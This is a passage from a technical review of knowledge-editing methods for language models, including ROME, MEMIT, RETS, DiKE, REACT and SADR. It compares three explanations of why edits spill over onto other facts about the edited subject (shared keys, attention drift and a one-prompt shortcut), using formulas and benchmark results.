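In an unedited model, the key for "Microsoft" is also the same in both prompts, so the layer returns the same value for both. The model still outputs "Bill Gates" in one case and "Redmond" in the other, so later layers must be able to extract different answers from the same value. The shared key therefore explains why the layer returns the edited value for other questions about Microsoft, but it doesn't explain why the model answers them with "Steve Jobs".

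Ye and colleagues attribute the overfitting to MEMIT training the new value on a single fact, which at least two rules fit equally well. The intended rule is to update the answer for this subject and this relation, but the model could instead learn the cruder rule of outputting the edit target whenever the subject appears. Both rules produce "Steve Jobs" after "Microsoft is founded by", so success on that prompt doesn't show which one the model has learned.

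They connect this to non-identifiability, a general result about language models. Many different models can fit the same training text perfectly and still disagree on prompts outside it. An edited model's behavior on those prompts depends on other features of the editing method, such as writing the change at the subject's last token, which allows the crude rule.

Neither rule describes the edited models exactly. In the 2026 rerun of EVOKE, ROME left the correct answer at least as likely as the target on roughly a third to a half of same-subject questions in the three larger models. Liu, Liu and colleagues' work on relations suggests how the correct answer can remain likely. They repeated the causal tracing experiment with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a clean output at the relation's last token raised the probability of the correct answer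 by 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. The effect was much weaker in Llama-2, at 0.06 points compared with 0.02 elsewhere.

A strong effect at the relation's last token is unsurprising, because that token was also the last token of the prompt. Their second measurement is more informative. At each layer, they converted the hidden state at that token into a ranking of the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 words suited the relation. The count rose until about layer 36 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Removing the MLP outputs reduced the count much more than removing the attention outputs did.

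After "is headquartered in", the model probably favours place names for any subject, which makes "Steve Jobs" less likely. The hidden state at "Microsoft" also still contains what the unedited layers added. When these two influences outweigh the edited value, the model can still answer correctly.

Sometimes both the question and the edit influence the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues used ROME to change Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL. When asked for Messi's club, the edited model answered Shanghai Shenhua. The answer was a football club, as the question required, but the edit seems to have made the model's whole representation of Messi more Chinese. EOS and similar scores would miss this error if the model still gave FC Barcelona a higher probability than "Chinese", the edit target.

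### Editing at the relation instead

If the problem is that the key doesn't contain the relation, one remedy is to take the key from a position that has information about both the subject and the relation. Liu, Liu and colleagues built an editor, RETS, that does this by editing the MLP at the last token of the relation. It edits layer 36 in GPT-2 XL and layer 18 in GPT-J, which are later than the layers ROME edits. By then, attention has also brought in information about the subject.

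The first version protected other facts about the edited subject but changed the answers for other subjects with the same relation. To limit this, RETS collects keys from prompts about other subjects and adds a penalty for changing the layer's output for those keys. In the formula, C + KₚKₚᵀ replaces C, where the columns of Kₚ are the collected keys.

The table gives results for GPT-J. The same-subject column shows the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer was more likely than the edit target, as in EOS. The other two columns show the usual neighbourhood and paraphrase scores.

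| Editor | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 48.5 | 79.4 | 99.0 |
| RETS without the penalty | 90.7 | 23.7 | 82.0 |
| RETS | 83.3 | 65.5 | 74.2 |

This is some of the best evidence for the shared-key account. Moving the edit from the subject to the relation shifts the side effects from one group of questions to the other, much as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of position because it also changes the layer, but ROME and RETS otherwise use nearly the same procedure.

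RETS has significant drawbacks as a remedy. It fails on about a quarter of paraphrases, while ROME handles almost all of them correctly, probably because a key taken from the end of a sentence depends more on the sentence's wording. Its generated text is also less fluent, scoring 542.4 compared with 620.5 for ROME. On Llama-2 the pattern is similar but milder, with same-subject scores of 53.6 for ROME and 83.1 for RETS, and neighbourhood scores of 77.4 for ROME and 72.3 for RETS.

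### Splitting what the model knows about the subject

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, leave the edit at the subject and try to change only part of the information there. Their editor, DiKE, trains a small network to split the subject's hidden state in two. The network receives h_s, the hidden state at the subject's last token, and h_r, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which does contain information about the relation:

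zʳ = f(W₁h_s + W₂h_r)

zᵘ = f(W₃h_s + W₄h_r)

The related part, zʳ, should hold the model's information about the relation the edit will change. The unrelated part, zᵘ, should hold the other facts about the subject. W₁ to W₄ are learned matrices and f is a nonlinear function. A second learned step recombines the parts as ĥ_s = W₅zʳ + W₆zᵘ.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The disentangling loss keeps each part similar to h_s while pushing the two parts away from each other and from the states of other subjects.
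- The constraint loss tests what each part contains. With zʳ in place of h_s, the model must still give the original answer for the chosen relation. With zᵘ in its place, the model must answer questions about the subject's other relations.
- The reconstruction loss penalises any difference between h_s and the recombined state ĥ_s.

This training happens once, before any editing. To make an edit, DiKE keeps zᵘ fixed and searches for a change to zʳ that makes the recombined state produce the edit target. It then subtracts everything in that state that came from elsewhere in the network, which leaves v*, the value the edited layer must supply.

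DiKE then chooses the new weights by minimising four squared errors together. Two are MEMIT's, for storing the new value and preserving old pairs of keys and values. The other two penalise changes that would show up in the unrelated part, for the edited subject and for the old pairs. Leaving out the nonlinear function f gives an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (W₃ᵀW₃ + E)⁻¹ Δ_MEMIT

Here E is the identity matrix and Δ_MEMIT is the weight change that MEMIT would make to store v*. The factor in front of Δ_MEMIT weakens the change in directions that affect the unrelated part. If W₃ stretches a direction by a factor σ, the update in that direction shrinks to 1/(1 + σ²) of its size. For example, the update is unchanged when σ = 0 and shrinks to a tenth when σ = 3.

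This factor affects the value but not the key. A question about Microsoft's headquarters therefore still retrieves the edited value, but that value should now interfere less with the answer. DiKE is thus meant to resolve the ambiguity in what the model stores under the shared key.

#### What FINE-KED measures

To test DiKE, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built FINE-KED, a benchmark of 3,085 edits to well-known subjects, each with one question about another fact that should stay the same. One edit changes the father of the US politician Mitch McConnell to Muhammad al-Jawad, and the test question is about McConnell's country of citizenship. A language model rated how similar the edited relation is to the tested one, from 0 to 10. They used these ratings to split the questions into 1,501 easy, 827 middle and 757 hard ones, and the hard questions have the most similar relations.

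The score, relational locality, is the percentage of questions on which the correct answer is the model's top prediction. It measures lost facts, not how often the model gives the edit target instead. These are the results for Llama-3 8B:

| Editor | Easy | Middle | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.4 | 63.0 | 49.6 | 62.8 |
| ROME | 56.8 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
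| MEMIT | 64.6 | 54.9 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 68.1 | 59.2 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| DiKE | 72.7 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 70.6 |

DiKE loses 10.3 points from the unedited score, about half of MEMIT's loss of 19.4. It still makes the new answer the top prediction on 99.1 percent of editing prompts. On CounterFact with the same model, its paraphrase score is 96.6 and its neighbourhood score is 82.8, both slightly higher than MEMIT's. DiKE also has the best average on the two older models, scoring 71.3 on GPT-J (87.6 unedited) and 55.0 on GPT-2 XL (65.8 unedited).

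Part of this gain might come just from giving the editor other facts about the subject. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this with a version of MEMIT that writes several such facts into the model along with each edit. It averaged 66.3 on Llama-3, better than ordinary MEMIT but worse than DiKE. The extra facts have nearly the same key as the edit, so MEMIT's update has to be a compromise between them.

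The difficulty levels also test the shared-key account. If only the subject determines the key, the similarity between the two relations should make little difference. MEMIT and DiKE fit that prediction on Llama-3, with nearly equal scores on easy and hard questions. Fine-tuning, which trains on the whole prompt without isolating a subject key, scores nearly 20 points lower on the hard questions. ROME fits the prediction less well than MEMIT and DiKE, because its score falls by 9 points.

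Many FINE-KED prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The name of the father of Mitch McConnell is". The keys for the edit and the test question are therefore similar but not identical. ROME still loses almost 28 points, so the damage doesn't depend on the keys matching exactly.

### Turning the edit on only when the question calls for it

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, leave the model's weights unchanged and alter its hidden states while it runs. Their method first computes a "belief shift" vector r, a direction that represents the edit. For an edit that makes Google the creator of the Apple A5 chip, it generates 512 pairs of sentences about the chip, with "Apple" in one sentence of each pair and "Google" in the other. It runs them through the model, summarises the two sets of hidden states with principal component analysis (a standard way to find the main directions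 in data), and turns the summaries into r with a learned linear map.

A classifier then decides whether to use that vector. It compares the model's hidden states for the query alone with those for the same query after an instruction that states the new fact. If their similarity after a learned transformation is above 0.5, REACT changes each hidden state h as follows:

h′ = h + α · sign(h · r) · r

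The learned number α sets the strength of the change, and the sign of h · r sets its direction. If the similarity is 0.5 or lower, h does not change. In principle this avoids the problem with the subject key, because the decision to change h can depend on the whole question.

REACT almost eliminates the edit target on EVOKE's same-subject questions. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GRACE, another editor that leaves the weights unchanged, stores its edits in a separate memory.

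| Editor | Target's probability (DP) | Correct answer's probability (CAP) | Correct answer beats target (EOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 60.30 | 25.26 | 21.40 |
| GRACE | 13.44 | 56.14 | 93.01 |
| REACT | 0 | 30.02 | 98.15 |

Under REACT the target disappeared, but the correct answer was still less probable than under GRACE. GRACE's edits carry over to only about 1 percent of CounterFact paraphrases, so its model probably behaves much like an unedited one on these questions. If REACT's classifier had withheld the edit on all of them, we would expect the correct answer to be about as probable as under GRACE. The lower figure suggests that the classifier often applied the edit when it should not have, and that the edit reduced the probability of both the target and the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues instead interpret the moderate probabilities as a sign of deliberate caution.

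These probabilities are also hard to compare with those in the original EVOKE paper. For MEND on the same questions, the REACT paper reports 67.95 percent for the target and 55.16 percent for the correct answer. These add up to 123 percent, which is impossible for the average probabilities of two different complete answers. The figures may instead be averages over the individual tokens of each answer, so it's safest to compare editors only within the table.

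REACT also improves the other overfit scores on Llama-3.1. With REACT, the correct answer is more probable than the target on 74.32 percent of prefix distraction prompts, compared with 25.97 percent for MEMIT, and on 92.28 percent of multi-hop questions, compared with 75.06 percent. But MEMIT gives the correct multi-hop answer a higher average probability, 42.42 percent against 30.87 percent, so suppressing the target evidently doesn't ensure that a model can use the new fact in reasoning.

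The method needs much more preparation than ROME. On one high-end graphics card, the classifier takes 12 hours to train and the rest of the system takes another 40. In the Llama version, the rest of the system has 1.04 billion parameters of its own. Zhong and colleagues trained it on CounterFact, and say that getting the best results on other data usually requires further training.

### Several edits to one subject

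The shared key also causes trouble when someone changes more than one fact about a subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a benchmark for this case called S²RKE. It has 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact.

They made a series of edits and then tested whether the first one had survived. With ROME, MEMIT and a related editor called PMET, the first edit did much worse when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned another. In GPT-J, two edits to one subject had keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded less often. ROME's formula helps explain this, because it sets the value for each edit's key exactly and has no term for preserving an earlier edit under that key. Fine-tuning and MEND were much less sensitive to a repeated subject,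 but they were also weaker editors overall.

Making all the edits together doesn't avoid the conflict. Suppose a batch contains a new sport and a new country for John Smith. MEMIT computes a separate value for each fact, then solves for a matrix that should return both values for the same key. No matrix can do this, so the least-squares solution returns roughly the average of the two. With a hundred facts about him, the average may produce hardly any of the new answers.

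Dong and colleagues tested this with 100 facts about John Smith and a matching set in which every fact had a different subject. The relations and objects were the same in both sets. These are the percentages of successful edits when they made all 100 at once:

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 71 |
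| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 67 |

MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with only two facts about one subject, and fell below 50 percent with ten. Edits worked better when their keys were farther apart. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they worked better when the relation came before the subject, and better still when the subjects were different.

The remedy, MEMIT-Merge, computes one value v for all the facts about a subject by minimising the sum of −log P_v(oⱼ | s, rⱼ) over every relation rⱼ and its new object oⱼ. The key stays the same, but the value now has to produce a different answer for each question.

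On Llama-3, one value stored under one key gave the right new answers to 71 of 100 different questions about John Smith, so a shared key doesn't force the model to give the same answer to every question about the subject. Apart from the weak penalty on "Microsoft is a", ordinary ROME and MEMIT edits don't train the value to distinguish between relations.

Liu, Si and colleagues improved on MEMIT-Merge with an editor called RoSE, which trains the shared value on several phrasings of each fact and replaces C with the identity. They tested it on S²RKE with queries written as instructions. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate was 75.5 percent with MEMIT-Merge and 86.7 percent with RoSE, and the paraphrase score was 52.8 with MEMIT-Merge and 63.8 with RoSE. RoSE needs all the facts about a subject at once, so it doesn't suit a model that receives corrections one by one.

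## Second explanation: attention is drawn too strongly to the edited subject

Storing the edit under the subject explains why the model retrieves the edited value for every question about Microsoft, but not why that value so often outweighs the rest of the question. Wang and colleagues propose that the edit makes some attention heads in later layers give too much weight to the subject and too little to everything else, which they call attention drift.

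An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. At the last token of a prompt, a head scores every position so far and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(q · uᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · uⱼ / √d)

Here q is a query vector that the head computes at the last token, uᵢ is a vector at position i that the head compares with q, and d is the number of components in each. The head's output is Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the content it reads from position i. (Papers on transformers also call uᵢ and cᵢ keys and values, but they are separate from the MLP keys and values that ROME works with.)

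The head computes both uᵢ and cᵢ from the hidden state at position i. An edit that changes the hidden state at "Microsoft" can therefore change both the information the head takes from that position and the weight it gives to it. Since the weights add up to 1, any extra weight on "Microsoft" leaves less for words such as "headquartered".

### The damage on GPT-J

Wang and colleagues tested 1,683 edits, drawn in equal parts from CounterFact and from a collection about popular Wikipedia subjects. They added two scores to the usual three. The relation score tests other facts about the edited subject. For the distract-neighbourhood score, they put the edited fact before a question about another subject, as in CounterFact+. Both scores compare the correct answer with the edit target, as EOS does.

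They also used GPT-4 to remove questions whose answers might reasonably change with the edit. If an edit makes Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen instead of a German one, his birthplace might change too, but his gender should not. These are the percentages for GPT-J:

| Editor | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Relation | Distract-neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.70 | 82.43 | 79.73 | 61.99 |
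| ROME | 99.58 | 79.45 | 11.94 | 30.42 |
| MEMIT | 95.47 | 81.42 | 25.78 | 38.00 |
| PMET | 92.67 | 81.49 | 27.68 | 39.79 |

(The paper prints two MEMIT rows for GPT-J. One of them repeats the Llama-3-8B results digit for digit, so this table uses the other.)

ROME lowers the model's neighbourhood score by 3 points and its relation score by almost 68. On the relation questions, the edited model gave the target an average probability of 48.4 percent and the correct answer 3.3 percent. On the distract-neighbourhood questions, the averages were 24.9 and 10.5 percent. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that adjusts attention and MLP outputs together but writes only the MLP part into the weights. It does slightly better than MEMIT but still lowers the relation score by 52 points.

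### Tracing the fault to attention

To find out which parts of the network spread the error, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-J after a ROME edit and recorded the outputs of its attention and MLP layers. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompts and copied in the recorded outputs, six consecutive layers at a time. On the distract-neighbourhood task, the edit as a whole lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying last-token attention outputs from the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points. Results on the relation task were similar.

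Those two effects add up to 8.33 points, well above the total, so they are unlikely to be separate causes. They look more like two stages of one process, in which the MLP writes the edited value at the subject and attention later carries it to the end of the prompt. The substitution doesn't show that the attention weights had changed, because it copies the heads' outputs, and a head that gave the subject its usual weight would still pass on the edited content.

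The researchers next measured how much the edit changed the attention weights themselves. For each head in the relevant layers, they computed the KL divergence between the last token's attention weights before and after the edit, then added up the results. This total had a correlation of 0.62 with the probability of the edit target on the relation task and 0.49 on the distract-neighbourhood task. On the relation task, it therefore accounts for about 38 percent of the variation in the target's probability. The distance that the edit moved the hidden state was more weakly correlated with that probability, at 0.31 and 0.01 on the same two tasks.

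They also tried to narrow down which changes in attention matter:

| Change in attention | Relation | Distract-neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| To the subject's last token, largest change in any head | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| To all other tokens, largest change in any head | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| To the subject's last token, all heads added together | 0.50 | 0.43 |

From these correlations they conclude that a few heads whose attention shifts strongly towards the subject cause most of the harm. The relation task supports this only weakly, because the largest single shift predicts the error barely better than the sum over all heads, and worse than the overall divergence (0.62).

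The best evidence comes from restoring the original attention. They stored the unedited model's attention weights for each test prompt and put them into the edited model, ten consecutive layers at a time, while leaving the rest of the edited model as it was. These are the relative changes in probability for the middle-to-upper layers, where restoration helped most:

| Task | Correct answer | Edit target |
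|---|---|---|
| Distract-neighbourhood | +28.6% | −54.0% |
| Relation | +739.2% | −89.6% |

The paper does not specify which figures belong to which task, but the starting probabilities suggest that the 28.6 percent increase belongs to the distract-neighbourhood task and the 739.2 percent increase to the relation task. After a ROME edit, the correct answer averages 10.45 percent on the distract-neighbourhood task. A 28.6 percent increase would raise that to 13.4 percent, close to the unedited model's 13.81, while a 739.2 percent increase would raise it to about 88 percent. On the relation task, a 739.2 percent increase from the full-dataset average of 3.29 percent would give about 28 percent, three times the unedited model's 8.83. The starting probability in this experiment was therefore probably lower than the dataset average, so it's safest not to convert the relative changes into final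 probabilities.

In a finer version of the test, they restored only the score that links the last token to the subject's last token. This had nearly the same effect as restoring all the attention weights in those layers, so a large part of the damage passes through that one link.

### Where the fault begins

Restoring attention shows that the extra weight on the subject does much of the harm. It does not show that the fault begins in attention. Suppose a head gave the subject weight w and read content c before the edit, and gives it weight w* and reads content c* afterwards. The change in what the head passes on from the subject is

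w*c* − wc = (w* − w)c* + w(c* − c)

The first term comes from the extra attention, and the second is edited content read at the normal weight. Restoring the attention weights removes only the first term. If w had risen from 0.2 to 0.6, restoring it would cut the edited content reaching the last token by two thirds, so the target would become less likely even if the whole problem lay in c*. The first term also contains c*, so extra attention to "Microsoft" would be unlikely to produce "Steve Jobs" unless the content there already favoured that answer.

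ROME and MEMIT also leave every attention parameter unchanged. Only the inputs to the attention heads differ after the edit, so with these editors the drift must come from the vector that the edit writes at the subject.

Wang and colleagues looked into how that happens. While ROME searches for its new value, gradient descent can make "Steve Jobs" more likely by changing the content that later heads read at "Microsoft", or by changing the hidden state so that those heads give it more weight. In 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, they blocked the gradient through the attention weights, which left the search with only the first route. (Attention could still shift as a side effect.)

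Ordinary ROME gave the target an average probability above 95 percent on these edits. With the gradient blocked, the edits split into two groups of roughly equal size, one above 95 percent and one below it, often far below. The specificity column here is the distract-neighbourhood score:

| Edits | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95 percent | Unedited | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
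| Above 95 percent | ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Above 95 percent | ROME, gradient blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Below 95 percent | Unedited | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| Below 95 percent | ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Below 95 percent | ROME, gradient blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

ROME can therefore write about half the facts without the attention route. For these facts, blocking the route undoes more than half of the damage to specificity, though the edit carries over to paraphrases somewhat less often. For the other facts, blocking it protects specificity about as well but makes the edit itself fail more often. The harder a fact was to write without the attention route, the more ordinary ROME had shifted attention, with a correlation of 0.75. The samples are small, and the test doesn't cover other facts about the same subject.

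Attention drift therefore extends the shared-key explanation more than it competes with it. Questions about Microsoft share one key, so later heads also compare their queries with the same edited vector uᵢ. If the edit has made that vector a good match for many different queries, heads will attend more to "Microsoft" whether the question is about its founder or its headquarters.

### Restraining the heads

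The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for the new value. At each step, it compares the attention weights under the trial vector z with those of the unedited model on the same editing prompt. It selects a head if the last token now gives the subject's last token more weight than any head in that layer gave it before the edit. The new value is then the z that minimises

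L(z) + γ Σ KL(W ‖ W_z)

L(z) is the editor's ordinary objective. The sum runs over the selected heads, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. W and W_z are a head's attention weights from the last token, W before the edit and W_z under the trial vector. In a test on 500 facts, raising γ from 0.005 to 0.08 changed the relation score by less than half a point, so the exact strength matters little. Penalising every head instead of only the selected ones worsened both edit success and specificity. On GPT-J, SADR lengthens a ROME edit from 7.8 to 9.65 seconds.

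They tried it with ROME, MEMIT and PMET on five models of 1.1 to 20 billion parameters. This table shows the results for ROME, with an arrow from the score without SADR to the score with it:

| Model | Relation, unedited | Relation, ROME | Distract, unedited | Distract, ROME | Paraphrase, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 85.7 | 19.3 → 29.9 | 56.0 | 47.1 → 50.5 | 91.2 → 89.8 |
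| GPT-J (6B) | 79.7 | 11.9 → 27.8 | 62.0 | 30.4 → 49.4 | 99.6 → 96.4 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 92.7 | 29.4 → 47.7 | 64.3 | 52.2 → 58.5 | 99.5 → 96.9 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 94.9 | 34.9 → 56.3 | 62.6 | 55.7 → 59.5 | 97.1 → 94.2 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 83.8 | 15.1 → 34.9 | 58.3 | 8.8 → 35.0 | 98.8 → 96.1 |

SADR helps on every model, but it recovers only 16 to 36 percent of the relation score lost to ROME, compared with 39 to 60 percent of the distract-neighbourhood score. The paper's summary gives improvements of up to 130.9 percent on relations and 295.8 percent on the distract-neighbourhood task, but these percentages make the gains look larger than they are because the starting scores are so low. The 130.9 percent is the increase in GPT-NeoX's relation score from 15.1 to 34.9. With SADR, that model still preferred the edit target on about two thirds of the questions about other facts. With MEMIT and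 PMET, the gains on relations ranged from 6 to 32 points.

SADR lowers efficacy by at most a quarter of a point with ROME, but by 2.5 points with MEMIT on GPT-NeoX. Paraphrase scores fall by 1 to 3 points with ROME, and the probabilities behind them fall much further. The target's average probability on paraphrases drops from 76.9 to 53.7 percent on GPT-J and from 64.1 to 47.0 percent on Llama-3, so edits made with SADR carry over less firmly to new wording.

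Wang and colleagues tested whether SADR does less damage simply because it makes weaker edits. On GPT-J, they weakened ROME in other ways, using fewer optimisation steps, a lower learning rate or a heavier penalty on changes to "Microsoft is a". SADR gave a better balance between edit success and specificity than any of these. With SADR, the target's probability on the editing prompt also stays above 99 percent, so the edit remains strong on that prompt.

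They also added the penalty to two quite different editors on GPT-J. With MEND, the relation score rose from 24.5 to 39.7, but the neighbourhood score barely changed from 11.8. Restraining attention to the subject evidently does not help an editor that overfits to the relation. With WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate side memory, the relation score rose from 25.2 to 36.4.

Much subject overfitting remains with SADR, for three possible reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edit may erase or obscure other facts about the subject, which no change in attention could restore. The penalty also applies only to the editing prompt, so nothing directly limits attention when the question is about the headquarters. The third possibility follows from the formula above. To answer a question about Microsoft, the model has to read the hidden state at "Microsoft", so it reads edited content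 even when the attention weight is normal. It can answer a question about Amazon without reading that position, which may be why SADR does better on the distract-neighbourhood task.

### Later evidence on attention

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) confirms that the new answer comes mainly through attention, but gives less support to the idea that excess attention causes the overfitting. The study split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each attention and MLP layer, then compared models before and after successful edits. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most of the increase in the edit target's log-probability.

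They found a similar pattern for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, in which the prompt states the new fact and the weights do not change. But on Llama-2-7B, in-context editing scored 0.86 for preserving the subject's other facts, compared with 0.53 for ROME. Attention can therefore carry a new answer to the edited question without carrying it to the others, at least in that model. On GPT-2 XL, in-context editing scored only 0.39. Cao and colleagues also built an editor that acts on attention and the hidden state in those same layers. It scored 0.32 and 0.33 on this test, so intervening where the answer arrives does not by itself solve the problem.

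Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, make the stronger claim that over-attention is how ROME and MEMIT edits succeed. They trained a single mask for many different edits. It sets some of the edited layer's MLP weights to zero, to make the old answer more likely than the new one again. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10 percent of the layer's weights reversed 82 percent of edits not used to train it. Across three models and both editors, the figure ranged from 68 to 82 percent.

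In both models where they examined this, the mask also removed most of the extra support that later attention layers gave the new answer. Since the mask changes only MLP weights, this is good evidence that the problem starts before those attention layers. When they kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

It's less clear that this shows over-attention in Wang and colleagues' sense. Holmov and colleagues measured how far attention's output favours the new answer, not the attention weights. That output will favour the new answer more if heads give the subject more weight, but also if the weight stays the same and the signal from the subject is stronger. The signal was certainly stronger. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the MLP's contribution to the answer from 0.13 to 4.55.

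Most edits also don't seem to need excess attention. ROME with SADR still makes the new object more likely than the old one on 99.8 percent of GPT-J's editing prompts, and most edits to GPT-2 XL still worked when Wang and colleagues blocked the attention gradient. The mask presumably removes part of the edited value along with whatever attracts attention to it, which would explain why the mask blocks so many more edits.

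Attention can also carry the old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) find that certain heads in later layers bring the original answer to the last token when an edited model returns to it. Ye and colleagues reduced MEMIT's overfitting on Llama-3.1-8B without constraining attention, by lowering the learning rate in the search for the subject's new hidden state.

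## Third explanation: training on one prompt teaches a shortcut to the answer

Storing the edit under the subject and drawing attention to it are faults of ROME, MEMIT and related editors. Plain fine-tuning doesn't compute a key for the subject, yet it usually overfits more than they do, and to the relation as well as the subject. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the cause in the main training loss, which all these editors share. Minimizing this loss makes the edit target more probable after the editing prompt. The editors differ mostly in how they change the weights to do this.

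An edit usually trains the model on only one statement of the new fact. The model can learn to produce "Steve Jobs" after "Microsoft is founded by" just by linking the words of the prompt to the name, without learning a fact it could use to work out where Microsoft's founder went to college. On this account, when a new question contains "Microsoft" or "is founded by", the edited model gives the answer that training linked to those words.

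### Two models that fit the same edit

Ye and colleagues put the argument formally, using the non-identifiability of language models. A model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the edit data consist of one sentence x*, "Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs". The KL divergence between these data and the model is then −log P(x*). It depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in that sentence, not on how the model continues any other text.

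Now imagine two edited models:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft is founded by | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | Steve Jobs |

If both models give "Steve Jobs" a probability of 0.98 after the first prompt, both have a loss of about 0.02 there. Model B has overfitted and model A has not, but the edit data can't distinguish them. Countless other models would fit the sentence equally well. (The same holds for the weights, since two models can answer every prompt identically and still have different weights.)

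Which of these models an edit produces depends on what Ye and colleagues call inductive biases, meaning anything in the original weights or the editing method that makes one solution easier to reach than another. For example, RETS, the editor that makes its change at the relation, also trains on the editing prompt, but its first version spread the new answer to other subjects rather than to other questions about the same subject.

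The argument shows that a perfect fit to the edit guarantees nothing about the model's answers to other questions, but it doesn't follow that editors will produce model B. Training on any finite text leaves the answers to other prompts undetermined, and language models still often generalise well.

Real editors also have slightly less freedom than in the example. ROME and MEMIT protect keys from Wikipedia, which rules out many models that would name Jobs as the founder of Amazon but does little to rule out model B.

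Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, looked for signs of the shortcut inside the model. They call the editing objective under-constrained, because it requires the model to predict o* without specifying how. In their definition, an edit has become a "subject-dominant shortcut" when

P(o* | s, r) ≈ P(o* | s)

so that the relation in the question hardly affects the probability of the target. By this definition ROME's edits to GPT-J take only part of the shortcut, because the target is much less probable on EVOKE's questions about the subject's other facts than on the editing prompt.

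Gradients averaged over 100 edits to GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B were large at both the last token of the subject and the last token of the relation when the search for the new value began. The model could therefore, in principle, have used either one to reach the target. After editing, causal tracing showed that the contribution of MLP outputs rose steeply at the subject and much less at the relation.

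The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME writes the new answer into the MLP output at the subject's last token. Restoring that output should therefore bring the answer back whatever the training prompts were. The measurement confirms where the edit is, but not that training on one prompt put the whole answer there.

Their remedy first finds a hidden state at the relation's last token, in a later layer, that makes the target answer likely. It then searches for a value at the subject that reproduces this state when the model processes the editing prompt. They report that this preserves the subject's other facts better than earlier editing methods.

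### Trials of ordinary remedies

If the trouble is too little training data, the usual cures for overfitting should help. Zhang and colleagues tried several of them on MEMIT, scoring the results with EVOKE. (Two of the cures, a limit on the size of the weight change and a spread over more layers, concern the strength of the edit more than its training data.)

Editing more facts together lowered the paraphrase score and most of the overfit scores only slightly. This fits the shortcut explanation, because a larger batch leaves each fact with as few training examples as before. The added examples are about other subjects, so they don't help distinguish model A from model B.

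GPT-4o wrote ten rewordings of each edited fact, such as "Microsoft was established by" for "Microsoft is founded by". MEMIT normally trains on the original statement and five copies of it with random text in front. In this trial, five reworded prompts replaced the copies. The edited model did better on paraphrases and worse on every other task.

More varied prompts made the overfitting worse, which is some evidence against the idea that a single prompt is to blame. But all of those prompts had "Steve Jobs" as their answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give the target however the sentence was worded. Models A and B would both pass all the extra examples, so training on the paraphrases couldn't favour A.

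GPT-4o also wrote ten true statements about each subject under other relations, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond". Adding five of them to the search for the new value improved all four overfit scores.

Here the extra examples do rule out model B, at least on the facts they cover. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the added facts took the same form as the test questions, so part of the gain on subject specificity is unsurprising. The gains on multi-hop questions, prefix distraction and questions about other subjects are harder to explain that way.

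Together, the last two trials suggest that the number of prompts matters less than whether some of them have a different answer. They also fit the shared-key explanation, because the added facts train the value stored under "Microsoft" to give different answers to different questions, much as MEMIT-Merge does when it stores several new facts about one person.

Ye and colleagues object that this remedy requires generating and checking extra examples for each edit, when editing is supposed to take little work. They see a different obstacle for editors such as MEND, which could in principle learn a good bias from examples. Training such an editor would require many well-edited models, and nobody has a reliable way to produce them.

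### Learn the Inference

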